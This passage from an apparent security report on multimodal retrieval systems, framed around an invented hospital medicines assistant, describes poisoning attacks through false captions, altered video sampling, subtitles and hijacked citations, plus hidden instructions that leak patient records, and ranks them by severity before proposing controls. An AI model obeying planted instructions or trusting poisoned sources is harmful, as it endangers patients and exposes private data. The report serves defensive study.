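Some retrieval systems could even supply the voice. In one of the extraction tests by Zhang and colleagues, the model MiniCPM-o answered in speech. Of 500 prompts to a store of general speech, 408 produced audio that another model judged the same as the retrieved recording. The medicines assistant answers only in text, so it cannot leak a voice in this way.

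A producer needs no audio skills to write a false title or description. They could label a recording about one drug with the name of another, or attach a summary that recommends something the speaker never said. Like false captions on pictures, this text can affect both the search and the answer, and the generator may read it without the recording.

### The music experiment

One of the few poisoning attacks that researchers have tested on a whole retrieval system for audio uses false labels. *Mental Damage* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that composes music from a typed request. The program searches 5,521 captioned music clips, adds the best-matching captions to the request, and passes everything to MusicGen, a model that generates the music.

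The attacker planted five false captions for each of 50 requests. Each caption began with words that matched the request, such as "calm study music", then described sounds suited to a different purpose, such as a horror film. Wen and colleagues measured the result with CLAP, a model that scores how closely a piece of audio matches a text.

| Captions retrieved | Share that were planted | Match with the attacker's aim, before → after | Match with the user's request, before → after |
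|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.0% | 0.28 → 0.48 | 0.33 → 0.28 |
| 5 | 90.8% | 0.25 → 0.45 | 0.31 → 0.27 |
| 10 | 47.2% | 0.21 → 0.41 | 0.29 → 0.30 |

The last row is the most interesting for a defender because the match with the attacker's aim nearly doubled even though more than half of the retrieved captions were genuine. In the earlier picture experiments, genuine evidence seemed to help the model resist the attack. Music may differ because a request for calm music, unlike a question about crushing a tablet, has no single correct answer, so the model can blend genuine and false captions without contradiction.

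The experiment has limits even as a test of music. CLAP both chose the captions and judged the results, and Wen and colleagues report no test with human listeners. The attacker changed only text, and the program compared text with text, so the experiment supports a warning about captions in audio collections but provides no evidence about altered sound in a corpus.

Wen and colleagues describe the security of audio retrieval as underexplored, and published tests on whole systems do seem very rare. Zhang and colleagues tested another complete system, which searched directly embedded recordings, but their attack extracted private material rather than planting false material. So the evidence that a retrieval system can leak recordings is stronger than the evidence that an attacker can poison one through altered sound. The hospital should keep path G on its list because each step is plausible,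 but there is no published success rate to list with it.

### What a model sees of a video

A ten-minute video at 30 frames a second has 10 × 60 × 30 = 18,000 frames. A system that samples 64 of them processes 64 / 18,000, or about 0.36%. This percentage overstates the loss because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the gap between sampled frames is a better measure. If they are evenly spaced, the gap is 600 / 64, or about 9.4 seconds. A warning that stays on screen for three seconds then has a 3 / 9.4 chance, or about 32%, of appearing in a sampled frame.

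*Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes 32 frames as a common default, though one model tested can read up to 2,048.

| Frames read | Share of 18,000 | Gap between frames | Chance of catching a three-second warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.18% | 18.8 seconds | 16% |
| 64 | 0.36% | 9.4 seconds | 32% |
| 2,048 | 11.4% | 0.3 seconds | 100% |

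Cutting the video into pieces before the search reduces the gap. If the system reads 32 frames from a 30-second piece, it gets about one frame a second. But a trainer might demonstrate a common mistake in one piece and correct it in the next, and the retriever might pick only the first. The cited video would then appear to recommend the mistake.

The medicines assistant instead takes still images when the scene changes. This works well for a new slide but may fail when a trainer replaces one number on a whiteboard, because most of the picture stays the same.

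Sampling can also give too much weight to something brief. Most viewers would miss a false image that appears for a thirtieth of a second, but if the system samples that frame, the model may treat it like any other. When 64 frames are sampled, that one image represents more than nine seconds of video.

Some newer systems score frames against the user's question and keep the best matches. Cao and colleagues found that this helps a model notice brief events that evenly spaced sampling misses. They also found that someone who supplies a video can alter it so that the system skips the frames that matter, and the model answers as if those frames did not exist. The researchers tested models that screen uploaded videos for harmful content, and gave them the files directly. A system that searches for frames inside a retrieved video, as *OmniRAG-Agent* does, makes a similar selection and may have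 the same weakness. For the hospital, the likely harm is an omission, such as an answer about an infusion that leaves out the video's warning.

### Subtitles, on-screen text and soundtrack

The words in a training video can come from four places, and different people may control each one.

| Words | Who usually supplies them | How they can mislead the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | The narrator | The recogniser makes errors, or someone alters the sound |
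| Subtitle file | The producer or a subtitling company | The file contains words the narrator does not say |
| Text in the picture | The producer | The system skips the frame or misreads the text |
| Title and description | Whoever uploads the video | The label describes something else |

The hospital may be tempted to use subtitles to save the cost of transcription. Suppose the narrator tells nurses to dilute a drug in 100 ml but the subtitle file gives 10 ml. The assistant indexes the subtitles, repeats the wrong volume and links to the right moment in the video. A nurse who plays it with the sound on would hear the correct volume, but one who watches on a muted ward computer would see only the wrong one, which would seem to confirm the assistant's answer. Comparing the subtitles with a transcript of the soundtrack could expose the mismatch, unless the producer had falsified the soundtrack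 too.

A model can also answer wrongly about a video when only the sound has been changed. *SoundBreak* (2026) altered only the audio given to a model that handles text, sound and pictures, and the model's accuracy on one set of questions about audio and video fell from 95.6% to 3.9%. This test also used a model without a retrieval system, so it measures the effect on the generator but not how often a search would return the altered video.

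The hospital can measure the subtitle attack on its own system without any of these techniques. A tester could copy a training video into a separate test index, change one volume in the subtitles, and count retrievals and wrong answers separately, as for a false leaflet. Running the test with and without the correct leaflet in the index would show how much that leaflet helps.

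## Citations that mislead the reader

In path J, a citation gives a wrong answer false authority, whether or not anyone has attacked the system.

### Four ways a citation can fail

| Failure | Example | Requires an attacker? | Would checking the claim against the source catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing source | The link leads to a leaflet that doesn't exist | No | Yes |
| Unsupported claim | The leaflet exists, but the cited page covers storage and not crushing | No | Yes |
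| Planted source | A false leaflet says nurses may crush the tablet | Yes | No |
| Citation attached afterwards | The model answers from its training, then cites a leaflet that agrees | No | No |

A planted leaflet and a genuine leaflet containing a manufacturer's mistake both pass the check, because the assistant's claim matches the leaflet's text. To catch either one, the hospital has to examine the leaflet itself, preferably before adding it to the corpus.

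A citation added after the answer is written can mislead even when the source agrees with the answer. Suppose a model learned a drug's maximum dose in training and cites the manufacturer's leaflet, which gives the same dose. If the manufacturer later lowers the dose, the model may keep giving the old one, now with a link to the new leaflet. Before the change, staff would have had no sign that the answer didn't depend on the leaflet.

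### Citation precision and recall

Researchers usually measure citation quality with two figures:

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

citation recall = claims with adequate support / all claims

Suppose the assistant gives the nurse five claims about the slow-release tablet.

| Claim | Citation | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not crush the tablet | Leaflet, page 3 | Yes |
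| Crushing releases the whole dose at once | Leaflet, page 3 | Yes |
| Flush the tube before and after each medicine | Training video, 4:10–4:25 | Yes |
| The drug also comes as a liquid | Package photograph | No, it shows only tablets |
| The liquid has the same daily dose | None | – |

Three of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 75%. Three of the five claims have support, so recall is 60%. Deleting the photograph would raise precision to 100% without giving the nurse any more evidence, so the hospital should report both figures. It should also look at which claims lack support, because recall counts all claims equally, even though the one about the liquid's dose could do the most harm.

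Both figures would be 100% if a planted leaflet supported every claim.

### What a reader needs in order to check

| Medium | What the citation should show | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The version, the page and the supporting passage | The nurse searches a long document or opens a different version |
| Image | The original picture, with the relevant region marked | A pharmacist checks the drug's name but not its strength |
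| Audio | Start and end times, with some speech on either side | The clip leaves out the drug's name or the word "not" |
| Video | Start and end times, and whether the words come from the speech, the subtitles or the picture | The nurse reads a false subtitle with the sound off |

Even a precise citation may be impossible to check. Most staff can't open the private incident reports, so a link to one doesn't help them verify the claim.

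Calculated figures cause a different problem, because no source states the result. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* describes how, in August 2026, Google's Gemini calculated the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. It subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a running total of 14,526 and answered 12,210, but the total also included arrivals on 1 August. If the medicines assistant multiplies a dose per kilogram by a patient's weight, it should cite the dose per kilogram and show the calculation.

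### How often assistants cite badly

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, reports one of the largest tests. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers to the same 30 news questions. The answers came from the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025.

| Assistant | Answers judged | Significant problem of any kind | Significant problem with sources |
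|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 675 | 76% | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 675 | 37% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 681 | 30% | 15% |
| **All four** | **2,709** | **45%** | **31%** |

Gemini accounts for much of the overall rate. Without it, about 18% of answers would have had a significant problem with sources. That category includes answers with no sources, so the figures don't directly measure citation precision.

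The journalists found that Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced plausible links to pages that did not exist, including some on the broadcasters' own websites. Perplexity attributed a description of Viktor Orbán's rule to a German news programme, but the page it cited did not contain it. Some assistants cited a site's front page, which makes a claim almost impossible to check.

When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity about the Gulf of America, the assistant listed nine VRT links but referred to only three in its answer. The others included articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak. The questions put to each assistant included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have encouraged irrelevant citations.

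The companies have replaced many of their models since then. The share of answers to the BBC's questions with a significant problem of any kind had already fallen, from 51% in its first study to 37% in this one. But later tests still found problems. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish repeat of the study, presented in January 2026, produced similar results. From July 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that answers to many of the questions were mostly reliable, but that the chatbots attributed claims to sources inconsistently.

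These studies all tested public assistants on news and civic questions. The hospital can fairly easily avoid one of the failures they found by having its software build each link from the index instead of letting the model write web addresses. It still has to measure unsupported claims itself and test timestamps and image regions separately.

### Answers from memory

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often models answer from memory while citing a retrieved passage. They took a fact, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original fact must have remembered it.

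Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of testable claims came from the model's memory. In the four larger models, at least 89% of these claims still carried a citation. Within the Qwen family, the rate was lowest in the smallest model and highest in the largest.

The rate also depended on how far the date was moved. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it was 8.5% when the date moved by two to five years and 17.6% when it moved by more than a century. So the test partly measures how often a model rejects an implausible source, and rejecting such sources would help against a planted leaflet. In about a quarter of cases, the same model's answer gave both the passage's date and the date it had learned in training, with a warning that the source seemed wrong, which would tell a nurse much more than either date alone.

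Abbas and colleagues also tested software that judges whether a passage supports a claim. It did no better than chance at distinguishing remembered claims from those based on the passages. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good reason to expect the check to fail in normal use, but it doesn't explain this result, because they had removed the original date from every passage. For one model, none of the 35 remembered dates appeared in the passage cited for it, yet the software missed the mismatch. Software that overlooks a wrong year may also overlook a wrong dose, so the hospital should test its own checker with altered numbers.

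### Taking credit from another source

A company may want its page cited even when the answer comes from somewhere else. Khan and Bhuyan's experiment in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) shows how an attack with this aim could work, though they did not set out to study one.

Researchers gave a model a question and five passages, and asked it to cite one passage after each sentence of its answer. They then copied four words from one of those sentences into a passage the model had not cited for it, and asked the question again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the article was still available.

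Adding the four words moved the citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. When the words were added to a passage from an unrelated question, the model still cited it in 2% to 11% of cases, whereas models almost never cited such a passage without them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) had found a similar rate with a much larger model, 116 of 936 cases (12%).

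Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that their developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers. This training did not make the agents' citations more faithful, although the experiment could have missed a change smaller than about seven percentage points.

A supplier would have a harder task than the researchers, who knew the model's exact words and placed the passage directly in its input. But answers about medicines often use standard phrases, such as "swallow whole with water", so a supplier could guess some of the wording. If the assistant then cited that supplier's leaflet for a rival's drug, the nurse could get a correct answer but open the wrong document.

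A system can also cite promotional sources when nobody has manipulated it. When the German broadcaster DW asked what Nvidia is famous for, half of Gemini's sources came from Nvidia, and DW thought the answer read like a press release. A drug manufacturer's page is a reasonable source for how to take its tablet, but a poor one for whether the tablet works better than a competitor's.

### Whether readers check

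Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions. The answers came with no citations, one or five, and the citations were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones.

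Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). A "check" meant moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address, so participants may have read a source for even fewer answers. The researchers' software found the relevant citations by searching the web for matching pages after the chatbot had written each answer.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes a larger experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Reference links raised participants' trust in AI search results, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. Ding and colleagues may have found a penalty for random citations because an address on an unrelated subject is easier to spot than a plausible but broken link.

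Neither experiment compared true answers with false ones, so they don't directly measure how much a citation makes a wrong answer more convincing. They do show that people trust an answer more when it has links, even if the links provide no evidence. In a survey reported in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), only one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. Nurses have more reason to check sources than people answering a survey, but less time. The hospital should therefore count how often staff open sources before it relies on staff to catch mistakes.

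### What displayed sources tell an attacker

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The RAG Paradox*, point out that when a system shows its sources to earn trust, attackers can learn where to plant false pages. An attacker can pick cited sites where anyone can post and publish there. The researchers tried this on ChatGPT and Perplexity with questions about people they had invented and about rare species.

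| Subject | System | Planted pages selected | Correct answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | ChatGPT | 99% | 100% → 5% |
| Invented people | Perplexity | 99% | 100% → 35% |
| Rare species | ChatGPT | 20% | 100% → 85% |
| Rare species | Perplexity | 40% | 100% → 85% |

The results for invented people are a worst case, since the researchers wrote both the false pages and the only genuine ones. The test was small, with five questions for each person or species. Choi and colleagues give one example of a successful attack in which Perplexity answered that its sources disagreed about the shape of a frog's snout, which is a fair warning to the reader. A newly approved drug would resemble the invented people more than a common painkiller would, because there would be few pages about it and little in the model's training.

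Outsiders can already map which sources AI tools cite on a large scale. Press Gazette's *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* describes how Searchable, an AI search visibility company, collected 244,725 citations from five AI search tools and chatbots. *Revealed*, from the British think tank IPPR, reports that ChatGPT used the Guardian in 58% of its answers about news. An attacker can't simply post an article on the Guardian's website, but Wikipedia is easier to edit, and it supplied 58% of the 108 sources that Radio-Canada counted in ChatGPT's answers for the EBU and BBC study.

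A single query does not reliably show how a system will respond. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) cites Hu and colleagues, who found a 33% inconsistency rate in whether Google's AI summary appeared when they repeated a query. An attacker can get around this by repeating the query many times.

Hiding the sources would give the hospital little protection. Anyone could guess that a medicines assistant reads manufacturers' pages, and suppliers know that the hospital uses the leaflets they upload. But staff would lose their only quick way to check an answer. The hospital should show the sources that support each claim and leave out retrieved items that the answer did not use. An attacker could learn more about the corpus from those extra links, and they don't help the nurse. Incident reports need neutral labels, because a title that gives the ward, the date and the drug could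 identify a patient or a colleague even if the reader can't open the report.

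## Ranking attack paths by severity of outcome

The hospital can't deal with all ten paths at once, so it ranks them by the harm each could do to a person. It considers the technique only afterwards, because the same technique can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose an attacker alters a number on a photographed label. In the fictional online shop that Nouyep and colleagues describe, a customer receives the wrong size of paint tin and sends it back, while in the hospital a pharmacist dispenses the wrong strength of a drug. The picture and the attack's success rate could be the same in both cases.

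Nouyep and colleagues' filter doesn't separate these cases, because they deliberately left out any fact about a system that affects only severity.

Even within medicine, one technique can lead to very different outcomes. Yang and colleagues planted two kinds of false report and altered the accompanying images in the same way for both. Some reports played down an urgent finding, so doctors might only observe a patient who needed immediate surgery. Others made a normal finding look suspicious, which could lead to an unnecessary procedure.

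### A five-level scale

The hospital's scale covers injury and loss of privacy, since its list includes both.

| Level | Effect on a patient | Effect of a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nuisance | None, but staff lose time | Nobody can identify the person concerned |
| 2. Minor harm | Brief discomfort that needs no treatment | A colleague learns something trivial about a named person |
| 3. Moderate harm | Temporary harm that needs treatment or monitoring | A colleague learns about a patient's treatment or a nurse's error |
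| 4. Severe harm | Major injury with eventual recovery | Sensitive details about a patient leave the hospital |
| 5. Death or irreversible harm | Death or permanent disability | A violent former partner finds a patient and attacks them |

The hospital grades disclosures by how they affect the person. No disclosure can be undone, so grading by reversibility would put them all on level 5.

Safety engineers use a similar scale. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, has four categories: minor injuries at worst, major injuries, one death, and several deaths. The hospital divides injuries more finely but has a single level for death, because it counts the people affected separately.

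*Safety Impact*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, adapts the IEC categories. One way a problem can qualify as negligible is if operators can keep the system safe with actions well within their abilities. The hospital doesn't consider operators' ability to do this when it sets severity levels. If nurses usually catch a wrong dose, fewer patients receive it, but it harms those who do just as much.

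Almost any wrong answer about medicines could kill someone with enough bad luck, and a scale that allowed for this would put most paths at level 5. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) sensibly limits analysts to a reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. The hospital rates each path by the worst outcome that a pharmacist can explain without assuming a second, unrelated mistake.

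### Differences within a level

Attack paths at the same severity level can still differ in how many people they affect. A false leaflet about a rare drug might affect two patients a year, while a false statement about a common painkiller could affect patients on every ward. The attacks Xu and colleagues label T2, which target whole families of future questions, tend to affect the most people.

Severity also depends on how long an attack persists. A leaflet planted in the corpus can affect every relevant answer until someone removes it, whereas an altered picture in one nurse's question affects only one answer.

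Some mistakes also leave time to step in. If a pharmacist dispenses the wrong tablets, ward staff can recall them before the patient takes any, but they can't recall a drug that a nurse has already injected.

The hospital also considers whether a reader would notice the error. An experienced nurse may notice a tenfold overdose of a familiar drug but miss a dosing interval of six hours instead of eight, and a working citation makes either mistake harder to spot.

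### Estimating exposure

Exposure is the number of harmful acts a planted item would cause in a month:

exposure = relevant questions × chance of retrieval × chance the answer changes if retrieved × chance the reader acts on it

Suppose that staff ask 500 questions a month about crushing slow-release tablets. (All the inputs here are invented.) The system retrieves a false leaflet for 70% of them, or 350. The leaflet changes the answer in 60% of those cases, or 210, and readers act on 30% of the changed answers:

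500 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 63 harmful acts a month

This is a count of crushed tablets, not injured patients, since some patients would tolerate the whole dose. If nobody discovered the leaflet for four months, it would lead to 252 crushed tablets. The formula also assumes that the leaflet is already in the index.

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, halving any one of them halves the result. The most important input is therefore the one with the widest plausible range. In the next table, one input changes at a time while the others keep their original values.

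| Input | Original value | Plausible range (invented) | Harmful acts a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant questions | 500 | 300–800 | 38–101 |
| Chance of retrieval | 0.7 | 0.4–0.9 | 36–81 |
| Chance the answer changes | 0.6 | 0.2–0.8 | 21–84 |
| Chance the reader acts | 0.3 | 0.05–0.6 | 11–126 |

The reader's behaviour matters most here and is the hardest input to measure. The hospital can count questions in its logs and test the next two inputs by putting a false leaflet in a separate index. But it would have to watch nurses work through simulated cases to learn how often they act on wrong answers.

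The result ranges from about one act a month, with every input at its lowest value, to 346, with every input at its highest. An estimate like this can distinguish dozens of acts from one or two, but not 63 from 70.

The inputs can also depend on one another. Suppose half of the 500 questions concern a new drug that neither the model nor the nurses know well. For these, the answer changes 90% of the time and readers act on half of the changed answers. For the other half, the figures are 30% and 10%. The simple averages are still 60% and 30%, but the total is now 84 acts instead of 63, because most of the changed answers go to the readers who are least able to spot them. The hospital should therefore measure how readers respond to the answers an attack would change, rather than to a general sample.

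### What the scoring standards miss

The hospital could adopt an existing scoring method instead. A useful way to test each method is to score a case in which a supplier with a valid account submits a false leaflet, and the system then gives a wrong answer with a working citation.

NIST SP 800-30, the US standards agency's guide to risk assessment, fits this case fairly well. Nouyep and colleagues describe its model as a causal chain from a threat source to an impact, so an assessor can end the chain with an injured patient. But the guide dates from 2012, before RAG existed, so the assessor has to work out the steps in between, such as a nurse opening the citation and finding what looks like confirmation.

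The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, the non-profit that manages it, defines integrity as the trustworthiness and veracity of information, which seems to cover a false leaflet. But FIRST also describes the loss of integrity as an unauthorised modification of data, and this supplier had permission to upload. One assessor could therefore rate the effect on integrity as high and another as none.

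The CVSS base score, usually set by the software's vendor, assumes a reasonable worst case across all the places where people use the product. A hospital can adjust the score for its own setting and select a "Safety" value if a flaw could predictably cause a major injury or worse. That value has no finer grades, so a broken hip and ten deaths count the same. Vendors can also report safety separately, but according to CERT/CC's *Safety*, the only ratings are "present" and "negligible", and FIRST excludes this rating from the score. FIRST tells organisations to consider the number of customers affected and any threat to life outside CVSS.

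CVSS also does not measure how often an attack works. Its attack complexity rating does not account for the number of attempts an attacker needs, so a photograph that fools the system nine times in ten would get the same rating as one that fools it once in ten.

OWASP has built a newer method on top of CVSS, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), for AI systems that act on their own. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. The score is

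AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

B is the CVSS base score. F is the sum of ten ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1, each for one of the system's abilities, such as its use of tools. T depends on whether anyone has demonstrated or used the attack, and M falls from 1 to 0.67 as the defences get stronger.

Suppose the false leaflet has a base score of 5.0. The medicines assistant might get 0.5 each for its use of ordinary language, its somewhat unpredictable answers and its partly hidden reasoning, and 0 for everything else, so F is 1.5. With OWASP's default values of 0.97 for T and 1 for M, the score is 5.0 + 5.0 × 0.15 × 0.97, or 5.7, which OWASP calls "Medium". Strong defences lower it to 3.8, which is "Low". An online shop with the same software and the same ratings would get the same scores for a false paint label.

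AIVSS produces this result because it starts from the CVSS base score, which doesn't include the Safety value, and because it gives 0 for autonomy when a person approves every action. It counts that person as a safeguard, but in the hospital that person is the nurse, whom the false citation persuades. The result is also partly due to OWASP having designed the method for systems that can act, which the assistant can't.

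Raters could also disagree, for example about memory. The assistant doesn't retain questions, which suggests a 0, but its false leaflet stays in a vector database, which OWASP mentions under the highest rating. A 1 would raise the score to 6.2, which is still "Medium".

OWASP's first four worked examples have base scores between 7.1 and 9.4 and final scores between 9.4 and 10.0, all of which are "Critical". OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equal, so an operator with those four problems would need another way to rank them.

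### Why multiplying ratings can mislead

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, and some multiply the two ratings to get a score. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that these grids can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, especially when the most severe risks are also the rarest.

Suppose a hospital gives one path a severity of 5 and a likelihood of 2, for a score of 10, and another a severity of 3 and a likelihood of 4, for a score of 12. The second path ranks higher. If a likelihood of 2 means ten acts a month and a likelihood of 4 means 60, the hospital is putting 60 acts that might each require some extra monitoring ahead of ten that might each kill a patient. That order is right only if one possible death matters less than six possible periods of extra monitoring.

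Severity levels are ordinal: they rank outcomes but don't measure how far apart they are. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. For this reason, OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores, although its own formula adds up ten ordinal ratings.

The hospital avoids the problem by ranking paths by severity and using exposure only to order paths at the same severity level. It can multiply the inputs to exposure because they are counts and probabilities, and an event with probability 0.6 is twice as likely as one with probability 0.3.

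This method would also rank a level 5 path that causes one act in a century above a level 4 path that causes 100 a month. To avoid this, the hospital asks its medicines-safety team to review any pair in which the lower-level path has at least 100 times the exposure. A mistake about severity also matters more under this method, because exposure cannot offset it. Two people should therefore assign the levels separately and record where they disagree.

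### The hospital's ranking

The severity levels and estimates of harmful acts in this table are judgements about an invented hospital. Only path A is backed by a calculation, which also uses invented inputs. "Many" means more than 100 harmful acts before staff discover the problem, "some" means 10 to 100, and "few" means fewer than 10. If two paths have the same severity level and estimate, the one that is harder to reverse or notice comes first.

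| Rank | Path | Severity (judgement) | Harmful acts (judgement) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **J.** Citation that lends false authority | 5 | Many | It needs no attacker, and the source makes a wrong dose look safe |
| 2 | **A.** False text page | 5 | Many | Staff often ask about crushing tablets, and the page stays in the corpus |
| 3 | **H.** Misleading video | 5 | Some | Fewer staff ask about infusions, but nobody can recall a dose already given |
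| 4 | **C.** False caption or metadata | 5 | Some | Staff may confuse two drugs, but the real package can reveal the mistake |
| 5 | **G.** Recording with a false transcript | 5 | Few | A wrong dose could kill, but the attack has many steps that could fail |
| 6 | **F.** Hidden instruction | 4 | Some | Patients' details leave the hospital and nobody can get them back |
| 7 | **B.** Altered photograph | 4 | Some | The pharmacist has the real package to compare |
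| 8 | **D.** One image that matches most questions | 4 | Some | It reaches every ward, but staff would soon notice the same picture under unrelated answers |
| 9 | **I.** Repeated questions that extract records | 3 | Some | Each question looks ordinary, but the private details may stay among colleagues |
| – | **E.** Altered image in a question | 5 | None at present | Staff can only type questions |

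For path J, the hospital counts only wrong answers that arise without an attack, because otherwise it would count the same crushed tablet under both A and J.

The last input to the exposure formula, the chance that the reader acts, works differently for path F. It is effectively 1 if the stolen details leave through a remote image, and equals the chance of a click if they leave through a link.

A pharmacist could reasonably put path B on level 5, because the strengths of some drugs differ enough that a mix-up could kill a patient. Path I could also move up if the incident reports contained the address of a patient in hiding. If the hospital plans to let staff attach photographs, it should estimate the exposure for path E before turning the feature on.

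## Controls that prevent an attack

Paths A to D and F to H begin when someone adds an item to the corpus, so the hospital can stop them earliest at the supplier portal and the crawler. Xu and colleagues found few defences that act there, so the hospital has to judge its entry controls mostly by reasoning. There is more evidence for controls at retrieval and generation, though most of it comes from text.

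### Deciding what enters the corpus

The cheapest control is to limit which files each supplier can add. The portal can require a second proof of identity at login and accept files only for the supplier's own products. A thief who still got into one supplier's account could falsify that supplier's leaflets but not a rival's. Neither measure stops a supplier from uploading a false leaflet for its own drug.

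Source tiers limit the effect an item can have after it enters the system. Nouyep and colleagues grade whole sources, but the hospital grades each item because one source can supply both checked and unchecked material.

| Tier | Items | What they may support |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Leaflets, photographs, briefings and videos that a pharmacist has checked | Any answer |
| Authenticated | Supplier uploads and guest briefings that nobody has checked yet | Answers about storage, appearance and ordering |
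| Open | Manufacturers' web pages | Background only, never a dose or a way of giving a drug |
| Restricted | Incident reports | Answers to the medicines-safety team |

Under these rules, the assistant can't advise a nurse to crush a tablet based only on a false sentence on a manufacturer's website. However, it will refuse more questions. If the only information about a new drug is on a web page, the assistant must say that it has no approved source and refer the nurse to a pharmacist. Software should apply the rules by filtering the search, since a model instructed to prefer approved sources may still use others. The software also has to recognise which questions concern doses, since it wouldn't apply the rule to a dose question that it misclassified.

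A pharmacist can't read everything, so the hospital has one review only items that mention a dose, a strength, a dilution or a way of giving a drug. Suppose, using invented figures, that 400 items arrive or change each month and 60 of them qualify. At ten minutes each, the review takes ten hours a month. Software can shorten this by highlighting what has changed since a leaflet's previous version.

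The reviewer needs to see what the model will receive (the extracted text, the resized picture and the transcript) as well as the original file. For a photograph, the pharmacist also needs to see the real package. Even a careful review will miss some errors, including any that the manufacturer made and repeated in every document.

A delay before indexing can keep false content from a short break-in out of the corpus. The crawler copies a changed web page, waits seven days, copies it again and indexes it only if the two copies match. If an intruder alters the page and the manufacturer repairs it after three days, the false version is never indexed. The delay does not stop an intruder who stays unnoticed for longer than the waiting period, or a manufacturer that publishes a false statement on purpose.

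The delay also holds back true corrections, and a week is too long to wait for a lower maximum dose. The hospital therefore needs a faster route for urgent changes, where a pharmacist confirms them with the manufacturer by telephone. It shouldn't let warnings skip the delay automatically, because a false warning could make staff withhold a drug that a patient needs.

### Cleaning files

Before indexing a file, software can remove the parts that staff don't see. One thorough method is to render the page as a browser would and keep only the visible words. This removes instructions from several hiding places, but it also removes useful hidden text, such as the descriptions some sites provide for blind readers. It doesn't remove instructions in plain view.

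The hospital also discards suppliers' captions and has its own model write new ones. This stops the false captions that Edemacu and Shokri tested, but not the edited pictures in Liang and colleagues' work. If a file carries a signed record of its origin, the software must check and store that record before it strips the metadata.

Re-encoding means opening a picture or recording and saving it as a new file, usually at a standard size or sample rate. This discards data outside the picture or sound itself. It may also disturb the fine changes that some attacks depend on, as changing the sample rate did in Sadasivan and colleagues' test. But heavy compression can blur the small print that a pharmacist needs to read.

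Re-encoding also does not change what a picture or recording means, so a wrong strength on a box, a cloned voice or a narrator's false claim remains. For training videos, the hospital is better protected if it ignores the producer's subtitle file and transcribes the soundtrack itself, although this introduces some transcription errors.

### Checking permissions before the search

In many systems, the retriever can read the whole corpus, whoever is asking. A permission check limits each search to items the user may see. This check has to happen before the retriever fetches anything. If the model receives an incident report and a later filter tries to remove private details from the answer, a hidden instruction or a clever question may get those details past the filter.

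The check also has to cover everything that software generates from a restricted item. When a staff member files a restricted report with a photograph, the photograph's caption and embedding need the same restriction as the report. Someone must also keep the permissions up to date, so that a pharmacist who leaves the medicines-safety team loses access that day.

For the hospital, this control conflicts with one purpose of the assistant, which is to let everyone learn from incident reports that few people are allowed to read. The safest solution is to keep the reports in a separate index for the medicines-safety team and have that team write short lessons, without names, dates or wards, for everyone else. The lessons take time to write and omit detail that a nurse might have found useful.

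With that arrangement, the model never reads a report when answering an ordinary employee, however many questions they ask. A hidden instruction in a leaflet also can't make the model retrieve a report when a nurse asks a question. Both risks remain when a member of the safety team uses the assistant, and permission checks don't protect against false leaflets, which everyone may read.

### Limiting what one source can supply

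The retriever can also limit how many items come from one source. If the model reads five passages and each company may supply only one, a supplier that uploads ten versions of a false leaflet still fills only one of the five. The hospital should count by company, since one company can own several websites and portal accounts.

A limit on passages per document sometimes removes good evidence. A leaflet's ban on crushing tablets may be on page 3 and its instructions for feeding tubes on page 5, and the nurse needs both. The hospital can allow more passages from an approved leaflet because a pharmacist has already checked it.

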